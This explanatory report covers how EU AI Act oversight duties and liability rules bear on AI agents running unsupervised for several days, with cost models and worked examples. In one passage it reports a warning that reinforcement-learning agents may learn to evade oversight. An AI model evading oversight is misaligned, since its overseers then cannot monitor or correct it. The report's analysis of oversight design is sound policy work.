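# Human oversight and liability rules for AI agents, and how far they limit unsupervised multi-day runs

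## What oversight rules require and what a multi-day agent run is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, with few or no human steps in between. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applications. Laws, sector regulators, courts, insurers and employers all give these companies reasons to keep a person involved when an agent acts. These reasons range in strength from rules that forbid an action until a person has approved it to rules that only determine who pays if it goes wrong.

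Oversight and liability rules matter more as agents take on longer work. In an unsupervised multi-day run, an agent works on one task for more than 24 hours with no person approving or watching its steps. A company might want such runs because the agent can work through nights and weekends without anyone attending to it. A rule might forbid them or make them too risky to try. It is still unclear how much of the demand for these runs the rules block, regardless of what agents can do.

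### One run from start to finish

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as software that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls other software (databases, web browsers, payment systems), carries out intermediate steps without waiting for approval of each one, changes things outside itself, and revises its plan when a step fails. The calls to other software are the main difference between an agent and a chatbot, which only produces text.

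Suppose a company that sells subscriptions discovers on a Friday that its billing program has overcharged some customers. At 6 p.m. a manager asks an agent to find the fault, fix it, and refund whoever paid too much. The agent reads the code and the payment records, tests a guess about the cause, finds it wrong and tries another. It waits overnight for a trial billing cycle to finish. The trial reveals a second fault that the first had hidden, so the agent redoes part of the work. By 6 a.m. on Monday it has taken perhaps five thousand actions, nearly all of them opening files, searching, editing and running tests.

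Those actions happen in a copy of the program that the company could delete without harm to anyone. Outside the copy, the agent also releases the corrected program to the servers that customers use, instructs the payment processor to send 312 refunds, and emails 312 people an explanation. A bad edit in the copy wastes a few minutes, but if a refund goes to the wrong account, the money is lost until somebody recovers it, and nobody can unsend the emails.

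The split matters legally. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal treatment depends on its field of work, the kind of outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and very little on how its builders designed it. On that view, a lawyer for the billing company would need to look closely at the refunds but could mostly ignore the five thousand edits and tests.

### Task length, running time and time alone

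People use three different measures for the length of an agent's work, and they often mix them up.

Task length is how long a skilled person would need for the same job. Say an engineer would spend forty working hours on the billing fault. Running time is how long the agent is at work by the clock: here 60 hours, a good part of it waiting for trial cycles. Time alone is the longest stretch between human inputs. If nobody looks in over the weekend, that is 60 hours too. If the manager has to approve the release, and does so promptly at noon on Sunday, time alone drops to 42 hours while the other two measures stay where they were. (It is still an unsupervised multi-day run, since 42 hours is more than 24.)

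The time a task would take a person can be much longer or shorter than the time an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from the nonprofit METR. So an agent might finish a task worth three days of an engineer's time in an afternoon. A run can also be very long without containing any long task. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for about a month in 2025. Restocking drinks or setting a price takes a person minutes, but small mistakes added up. Claude kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version with better models did much better in Anthropic's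 own offices, but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation 5.

OpenAI's figures about its own staff are easy to mistake for measures of how long agents run unsupervised. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The few days describe the length of the task, not time without supervision, since people direct the work. OpenAI also reported 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organization. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objected to reading this as a tripling of research speed, because the figure counts running time and not results. The figure also doesn't show how long agents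 run alone. 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, which could be one agent running around the clock or 25 agents running for an hour each, and OpenAI's researchers often run several at once.

An unsupervised multi-day run is defined only by how long it lasts, and only usage records can show how common such runs are. But the best-known measurements of agents are of task length.

### What METR's time horizon measures

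METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the average of the successful attempts as the task's length. (The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating.) Then it has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

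p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

Until the autumn of 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November 20 update added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours of skilled work, more than three ordinary working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around one hour in March 2025.

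METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of progress.

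The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's horizons are far beyond the flat stretch, so the early gains overstate progress more than the recent ones do.

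METR says its time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can act autonomously. Agents also have a 50% failure rate on tasks at their horizon, and the failures are not spread evenly. When METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

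Results are weaker on less well-defined work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR's ratings of models on such tasks have improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from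 the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute applies to employees.

When a software task has a checkable answer, agents can already handle jobs large enough to make leaving them unsupervised for a weekend attractive. Many companies would still want a person nearby for work that depends on judgment, even if no rule required it.

### Where the person stands, and what the rule demands

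A human in the loop must act before the system's action or decision takes effect, like a manager who has to approve a release on Sunday. A human on the loop monitors the system and can step in, but the system proceeds without approval. An example is an engineer on the night shift who follows the agent's log and can stop the run.

One run can mix these arrangements. Nannini and colleagues describe autonomy as a range, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. A company can choose a different level for each kind of action. For example, it might require approval for refunds, have someone watch the release, and assign nobody to the edits and tests. An unsupervised multi-day run goes more than 24 hours at a stretch with nobody approving or watching the agent's actions.

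The rules that put people in these positions work in three ways.

An approval rule forbids an action or decision until a person has approved or made it. In many countries, for example, a pharmacist must not dispense an antibiotic until a doctor has prescribed it. This applies even though the pharmacist may well know more about the drug than the doctor.

A control rule requires limits, logs, monitoring or a way to stop the system, but not approval of each action. Heavy trucks in Europe, for example, have to carry a device that records driving hours and another that caps their speed, but nobody approves the individual trips.

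A responsibility rule determines who must answer or pay for harm and lets them choose how to supervise. In many places, for example, a dog's owner must pay if the dog bites a visitor, but can choose whether to prevent bites with a fence, a leash or training.

These should be kept apart because they respond differently when agents get better. Under an approval rule, even an agent that never made a mistake would have to wait for the manager. Only a change to the rule would help, and lawmakers do make such changes. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in June 2026 the EU postponed the strictest duties in the AI Act, its general law on AI. Approval rules usually don't specify how much review an approval requires, so the manager might look into 312 refunds one at a time or approve them all by pressing a single button.

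The same control rule can require more or less human oversight as agents improve. A better agent sets off fewer alarms, so the people on call have less to do. But Nannini and colleagues warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, may learn to evade oversight, in which case a more capable agent would need heavier monitoring to satisfy the same rule. Responsibility rules can also lead to more or less supervision. A company whose agent rarely errs has less reason to pay someone to watch it, but companies also give better agents bigger jobs, where a rare mistake can cost more than frequent mistakes in small jobs.

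### Length, actions or neither

A rule could limit how long runs last, or which actions a run may complete, or neither.

Under a rule that requires approval for every refund, the billing agent can still work alone from Friday to Monday. It fixes the fault, prepares the 312 refunds and leaves them in a queue for the manager. The run is as long as before, but the payments have not been made when it ends. If the remaining work depends on an approval partway through, the same kind of rule splits the run in two, and the time lost depends on how quickly the manager answers. A control rule that requires a person at the screen the whole time would directly limit the run's length, and queueing actions for approval would not avoid that limit. If logs and an alarm are enough, the agent can still run all weekend. A responsibility rule does not formally limit the run's length or the agent's actions, but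 a company that fears a lawsuit may still keep an engineer on shift.

The demand held back by a rule is the set of runs a company would start if the rule were removed and the agent stayed unchanged. If the agent would fail at the job half the time and the company would have had an engineer supervise it anyway, the rule has held back no runs, however strict it looks. Rules can be the binding limit only where the agent is good enough to run unsupervised but a person is still required to be there.

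## What economic reasoning predicts about rules and demand

Before each refund goes out, the billing company can pay somebody to look at it. Looking only helps if the refund is wrong and the reviewer notices, so the company gains from a review when

c < p · d · L

where *c* is the cost of the review including any delay, *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and *L* is the loss the company would bear if it went through.

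Suppose a review costs $5, with $2 for two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour and $3 for the half hour the agent spends waiting. The reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, and each one that gets through costs the company $20,000. These numbers are illustrative, and only experiments can settle *d*. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a review saves 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $10 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better agent takes only one harmful action in five thousand, the review saves $2 on average, and the company would rather skip it. The review breaks even when one action in two thousand (0.05%) is harmful.

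*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same condition for software that reads financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because errors in different fields cause different losses. No single threshold suits all of an agent's actions either. At $5 per review, no sensible company would check each of the billing agent's five thousand edits and tests.

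An approval rule applies whatever the value of *p*. When *p* is 0.1%, the rule adds no cost, because the company would have reviewed the action anyway. At 0.02%, the company loses $3 per action, and with a perfect agent it would lose the full $5. So as agents improve, companies stop reviewing actions voluntarily, and an approval rule holds back more demand.

### What else changes when agents improve

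When an agent's error rate falls, the stakes or the volume of its work usually change too. If a better agent is given a bigger job and the possible loss rises to $100,000, a review at a 0.02% error rate again saves $10. Volume can also grow faster than accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people develop them, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

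*Flow-by-Flow* also notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so *d* probably falls along with *p*. Meanwhile *c* can rise, because it's hard to pay people to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if a company pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $1 of effort per action, and the company pays a bonus whenever the action turns out right. If the error rate is 0.1% and checking catches half of the errors, it raises the chance of a right result by only 0.05 percentage points. The bonus would have to be $2,000 to make checking worthwhile, and the reviewer would collect it on nearly every action. At an error rate of 0.02%, the bonus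 would have to be $10,000.

No company would pay that. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors and rewarding reviewers who catch them. If 2% of actions are planted errors and each catch earns $100, a careful reviewer makes $1 per action on average, however good the agent is. The impossibility result also assumes the company can't observe effort. A company that can see whether the reviewer opened the customer's account is in a better position.

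*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of earlier work on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, says companies might instead delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Of these, only relying on the AI entirely would produce more unsupervised runs.

An approval rule prevents the company from dropping the reviewer, but the inequality doesn't imply that the reviewer will read carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. The review then takes a few seconds and catches very little, and most of the remaining cost comes from waiting for approval.

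The inequality also treats every action as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread through later, unreviewed actions. When errors spread this way, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. Otherwise, the cheapest policy is to review all of them or none, depending on whether the expected harm from one action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. In the paper's example, the company should review about a fifth of the agent's actions when the expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, and 92% when it is 80% of that cost. Errors can spread through more steps in a long run, so some review may be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each action alone doesn't justify it.

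*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this kind of break-even reasoning on AI reviewers in 540 separate sessions of Anthropic's coding agent. Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near the break-even point. When a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it meant an expected loss of 30 minutes, 54% of the reviewers checked every line. Partial checks would have had some value in that setup, so all-or-nothing checking wasn't the best policy. The results are not direct evidence about how people would behave.

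### What waiting costs

Suppose an agent works for 48 hours at 100 actions an hour, and 1% of its actions each need a person's approval before taking effect. The agent needs 48 approvals. If each takes 30 minutes and the agent stops for every one, the run takes 72 hours.

That assumes somebody answers within half an hour at any time, including nights and weekends. Suppose instead that the run starts at 6 p.m. on Friday, the agent needs an approval after every hour of work, and the manager answers only from 9 to 5 on weekdays. The agent stops at 7 p.m. on Friday and waits until 9:30 on Monday morning. It then gets six approvals each weekday and finishes on the Wednesday of the following week. The run takes nearly twelve days, of which the manager spends 96 minutes reading.

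Under either schedule, the agent never works for more than an hour without a person, which rules out unsupervised multi-day runs. The delay can also make an otherwise worthwhile review unprofitable. If the overcharging forces the company to stop taking orders, at a cost of $100 an hour, the half-hour wait costs $50 and brings the total cost of the review to $52. At an error rate of 0.1%, the review still saves only $10.

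### Holding actions for one final review

Most of the delay disappears if the agent can queue its actions for approval, as it can with the refunds in the billing example. A reviewer then checks all 48 actions in 96 minutes at the end, and the run takes just under 50 hours. An approval rule therefore limits long runs mainly through the approvals that can't wait, regardless of the total number.

Some approvals can't wait until the end of the run because later steps depend on the effects of earlier ones. If a second billing fault only shows up when real customers are charged, the agent has to release the first correction to find it, and someone has to approve that release during the run.

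Circumstances can also change while an action waits in the queue. Over the weekend, some customers may dispute the charge with their bank, and a refund approved on Monday would then pay them twice. The agent could check again just before sending the money, but if it changes the refund, the manager hasn't approved the new version. Offers can also expire and appointment slots can fill up during the wait.

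Holding actions also lets mistakes accumulate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes errors that an agent keeps and reuses, so one wrong state affects several later steps. If the agent misreads the list of overcharged customers in the third hour, it may base all 48 held actions on that mistake. The reviewer can reject them, but the company has lost 45 hours of work. Completing the actions and undoing them later is a poor substitute, because restoring a system doesn't reverse effects outside it.

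A final review may also catch less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably find agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise while the agent works. One reason, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), is that the violation may lie in the sequence of steps. An email can look harmless even though the agent wrote it after reading confidential data that the recipient shouldn't see. This argument is conceptual and isn't backed by an experiment, but it suggests giving the reviewer a record of the agent's steps as well as the finished email, which raises the cost of the review.

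A few approvals that can't wait are enough to prevent a multi-day run from being unsupervised throughout. One approval at the midpoint of a 48-hour run delays the work by only half an hour, but it leaves no unsupervised stretch longer than 24 hours. The interruption makes little difference to the company if the manager can take a phone call on Sunday.

### Liability as a reason to take care

*L* is the loss the company bears, which may be much less than the harm it does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automating work to keep falling while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. They argue that companies will then profit from running agents they haven't checked, while other people carry much of the risk. Liability law can bring *L* closer to the full harm by making companies pay for it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*,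 argues that AI largely fits existing liability rules, though many legal scholars think it is too opaque and unpredictable for them.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the standard economic account, in which a party that might cause an accident spends *x* on care. Care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h.

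Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears the full sum x + p(x)h, so its own interest leads it to choose the best level of care. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If the court sets that standard at the best level, the company meets it, because taking less care would make it liable for the full harm. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, provided the court knows enough to set the standard correctly.

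But suppose a court treats human review as the standard of care and doesn't adjust as agents get better. With the same $5 review, the company's expected costs per action are:

| Chance of harm | Strict liability: review / no review | Negligence, court expects review: review / no review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15 / $20 | $5 / $20 |
| 0.03% | $8 / $6 | $5 / $6 |
| 0.02% | $7 / $4 | $5 / $4 |

At 0.03%, the company drops the reviewer under strict liability but keeps one under negligence. Under negligence, a company that reviews doesn't pay for the errors the reviewer misses, so it reviews if c < pL, whatever the value of *d*. Fear of negligence suits can therefore lead a company to keep a reviewer who catches almost nothing. Reviewing loses this extra legal advantage if the court awards only the harm that a review would have prevented. At 0.02%, even the outdated standard doesn't keep the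 reviewer, because being negligent and paying damages is cheaper than reviewing.

The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects how many runs companies start. At an error rate of 0.1%, an action worth $12 to the company doesn't cover its $15 cost under strict liability. Under negligence the action costs the company $5, so it goes ahead, and the victims bear the remaining $10 of expected harm. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first developed this point about levels of activity. Strict liability should therefore prevent more runs where agents are still risky, while a negligence standard that is slow to change should prevent more where they have become reliable.

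Companies that can't pay for the full harm have less reason to be careful. Suppose a company has only $8,000, a review costs $5, and the chance of harm without the review is 0.1%. Under strict liability, the review lowers the company's expected liability from $8 to $4, so the company stops reviewing. Under negligence, the review removes the whole $8, so the company continues. With only $4,000, it would stop under both rules. Companies with the fewest assets may therefore be the most willing to run agents unsupervised, unless the law also requires minimum assets or insurance.

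For insured companies, the effect depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose a policy covers 80% of the loss. When the chance of a loss is 0.1%, a review then saves the company only $2 directly, less than the $5 it costs. But if the insurer can observe whether actions are reviewed, it can charge $8 less for each reviewed action, which brings the company's saving back to $10. Shavell shows that an insurer that can't observe care will generally leave part of the risk uninsured, so that the company still has some reason to be careful. Agents' logs could make care easier to observe, and actual policies may simply require review.

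All of this assumes that the company knows *p*. If the true rate is 0.1% but the company believes it is 0.02%, it will skip a review worth $10 because it thinks the review is worth $2. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how liability should address such overconfidence. A manufacturer chooses how accurately an AI predicts the facts, such as whether a patient has cancer. The user chooses how much effort to spend working out what follows from them, such as whether the patient would benefit from an intensive treatment. Making the user fully liable works best when the user estimates the AI's accuracy correctly. When the user overestimates it, shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can help, since the manufacturer otherwise profits from the user's mistake. The user makes the final decision in this model, so it fits an agent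 that needs human sign-off better than one running alone.

### A model of penalties and real oversight

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) analyses contracts for AI-produced work, such as an audit or the reading of a scan. The buyer can't see whether the seller still has people able to step in when the AI fails. The seller can make its claim to have them believable by pledging to pay if the work fails. Because buyers can't always prove a failure, the pledge has to exceed the loss. If they can prove it half the time, the pledge must be twice the loss.

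English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer supposes that they might accept keeping capable people available as such an interest. This creates a circle, because courts would see an interest to protect only where pledges work, and pledges work only where people expect courts to enforce large ones. If people expect a multiple *m* of the actual loss, the multiple courts enforce on average is

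D(m) = 1 + λF(m)

where F(m) is the share of cases in which *m* is large enough for the pledge to work, and λ is the most that courts would add on top of the loss. A fixed point is a value of *m* at which expectation and enforcement agree. For England, with λ = 3, Bauer finds fixed points at 1, 1.77 and 4.

The arithmetic is correct. Starting from a multiple of 2, the formula gives 2.38, then 3.12, then 3.98, and settles at 4. Starting from 1.6, it gives 1.23 and then 1. At 1, courts enforce only the actual loss, no pledge is convincing, and sellers stop maintaining the human backup because nobody pays extra for it. Insurance matters because a pledge beyond the seller's means isn't convincing. If a gap in insurance leaves sellers able to cover only 1.5 times the value of a job for three periods, the multiple falls to 1 and stays there after insurance returns. The multiple recovers if the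 gap lasts one period.

A proof checker verified the logic behind this irreversibility, so the doubts are about the premises. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question, and a single ruling against it would keep *m* at 1, the value the model already uses for the United States. The value of λ for England comes from one line of litigation, in which courts allowed a default interest rate four times the normal rate.

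The threshold at 1.77 also depends on courts enforcing the largest permitted multiple whenever they recognise the interest. Bauer acknowledges that the threshold disappears if courts enforce only the multiple people expected. Starting from 2, the formula would then give 1.46, followed by 1. Sellers might also avoid the problem by writing the pledge as a price adjustment, which the penalty rule doesn't cover.

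The model has no term for how long an agent runs. It suggests that human oversight may be nominal where courts won't enforce large pledges, so more runs would be unsupervised in practice. But Bauer excludes work that can be checked with certainty, including much of the software work for which long runs are most attractive.

### How a clear rule can raise demand

Rules can also increase demand for unsupervised runs by clarifying the law, because companies that don't know what it requires may supervise more than they have to. Shavell shows that when courts might misjudge a company's care, or set the standard unpredictably, companies tend to take excessive care to avoid liability. At an error rate of 0.04%, a $5 review saves only $4 and isn't worth doing. But if the company thinks there is a 70% chance that a court will call an unreviewed action negligent, skipping the review exposes it to an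 expected $5.60 in liability, so it keeps the reviewer. If a regulator then establishes that spending limits, logs and a stop button are enough, the company can drop the reviewer and let the agent run through the weekend.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a stronger version, a safe harbour for agents. A company that keeps its agent within limits authorised by the affected community would owe no more than a bond it posted in advance. Outside those limits, its liability would be uncapped. Companies would then have a reason to seek the limits instead of avoiding them. But the cap weakens the incentive to take care. With a cap of $4,000, a review at an error rate of 0.1% saves the company only $2, so the safe harbour's conditions would have to require the care that the company no longer has a reason to take.

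Whether a clear rule leads to more unsupervised runs depends on what it requires. A clear rule requiring human approval might persuade a cautious company to start using agents, because the company would know how to comply, but the agents would still have to stop for any approval that couldn't wait.

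## What the EU AI Act says about human oversight

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it covers companies anywhere that put an AI system on the EU market, and systems whose output people use in the EU. The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in professional work. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer.

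The Act almost never requires a person to approve what an AI system does. Its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, and nearly all of these duties are control rules. None takes effect before 2 December 2027.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system's risk classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, companies should look for that purpose in the provider's information and documentation. An agent that works for a week falls into the same class as one that works for a minute if both have the same intended purpose.

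The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. The first applies if the system is itself, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws (a medical device, for example) and needs a third-party safety assessment. The second applies if the system's use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

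Agents that do office work will mostly fall under the Act through Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, further narrowed the product route. Software that only assists users, improves performance or automates a service no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A system with an Annex III use can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) allows this in four situations. In recruitment, the system might do a narrow procedural job, such as converting CVs to a common format. It might improve a person's finished work, such as the wording of a job offer. It might look for patterns in past decisions, for example to flag a recruiter whose scores have drifted from their usual level, as long as it doesn't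 replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review. Or it might prepare material for an assessment, for example by translating applications. A provider that relies on one of these exemptions has to document its reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, can't qualify for any of them.

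Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Its *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished work. Splitting an agent into several smaller ones doesn't avoid the classification either. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the draft treats agents that coordinate their actions as one system, and leaves out only components that are truly separable and do procedural or preparatory work.

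Many agents have no single purpose. If a company uses a general office agent to screen job applicants, the company can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the design duties that follow. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must then hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can easily add that sentence to its terms. The employer would then have to prove that an agent it didn't build and can't inspect meets the Act's requirements. For general-purpose agents, this may be a bigger obstacle than anything in the oversight rules.

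### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is mostly a design standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

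Article 14(4) then names five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
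- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These are control rules, which require that a person *can* step in but don't require the agent to wait for anyone. They are still harder to meet for an agent than for a chatbot, where a stop button only has to end the conversation. If somebody stops an agent that has sent 900 of 1,850 rejection emails, only about half the applicants have an answer, and it isn't obvious that this is a safe state. A provider would have to design the agent to finish or cancel a batch before it halts.

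The Act doesn't make clear whether someone has to watch an AI system while it runs. A strict regulator could argue that oversight must be effective during use, and that a stop button is useless if the only person who could press it is asleep. The regulator could add that more autonomy calls for more oversight, so an agent working alone for three days needs more of it than one that stops every hour. A company could answer that Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, that the word "proportionate" qualifies the whole list, and that an alarm that wakes an engineer makes that engineer able to intervene. No court has ruled on the question because the duties don't apply yet.

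The company's reading seems closer to the wording, since the drafters could have required a person's confirmation here, as they did in the next paragraph. Article 14(5) forbids a deployer to act on an identification by a remote biometric system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* defines biometric identification as automatically recognising people by comparing features such as their faces with stored data. If a camera system at a large venue matches a visitor to a list of banned people, in a country where that is legal, two trained employees must each confirm the match before a guard turns the visitor away.

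This rule does require human approval, but it covers only one type of use, and EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate. It also doesn't limit how long a system can run. The system can scan faces all weekend while its matches wait for confirmation, although a match is useless if the visitor has left by the time someone confirms it.

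### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 gives people the means to oversee a system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these people need competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system using the provider's instructions, but the article sets no interval and doesn't mention live observation. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

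| Provision | What it demands | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1)–(4) | The provider builds in the means to monitor, understand, override and stop the system | Control |
| Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Approval |
| Article 26(1)–(2) | The deployer follows the instructions for use and assigns competent overseers | Control, unless the instructions require sign-off |
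| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system, suspends it if it may present a risk, and reports serious incidents | Control |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer keeps the system's logs for at least six months | Control |
| Article 26(10) | Police get authorisation to search for a suspect with biometric identification after the event | Approval |

The duties in Article 26(5) favour frequent checks. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. A company that leaves its agent unchecked from Friday to Monday may have nothing to report, but it would have trouble arguing afterwards that it was monitoring the system.

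Article 26(10) covers police who use an AI system to search recorded material, such as camera footage, for a particular suspect. They need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They can get it beforehand, or without undue delay and at most 48 hours later, so one of the Act's few approval rules allows a search to run for up to two days without approval. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. Police also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

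Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 14(3) lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, the deployer has to comply, so the provider has turned a control rule into an approval rule, but only for its own customers. The Act leaves compensation for harm to other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive, and a provider worried about lawsuits has good reason to write cautious instructions. A competitor could offer a similar agent with looser instructions, as long as its oversight measures still match the risks.

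### Two agents that work for three days

Suppose a retailer has 2,000 applications for 50 jobs. At 6 p.m. on Friday it starts a recruitment agent, which reads every CV, interviews some applicants by chat and ranks all 2,000. By 6 p.m. on Monday the agent has booked 150 interviews and written 1,850 rejections.

This agent is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. In another example, the Commission rules out the Article 6(3) exemptions for a matching system because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The retailer's agent also scores individual people, which almost certainly counts as profiling. A separate program that only books interviews for candidates a recruiter has already picked might not be high-risk.

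Articles 14 and 26 do not require a recruiter to approve the 1,850 rejections, though data-protection law has its own limits on decisions made without a person. The retailer has to tell the applicants that it is using the system, assign a competent overseer, monitor the run and keep the logs. The cost depends mainly on how much watching counts as monitoring. At the $60 an hour used in the earlier examples, paying a reviewer to watch all 72 hours costs $4,320. If a recruiter needs three minutes per application, reading all 2,000 takes 100 hours and costs $6,000. Constant watching would therefore use up most of what the agent saves.

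If a recruiter checks on the agent for 15 minutes twice a day, monitoring costs $90. The agent still works for three days, but the run is no longer unsupervised. If an alarm and an on-call recruiter are enough, the run can be unsupervised throughout.

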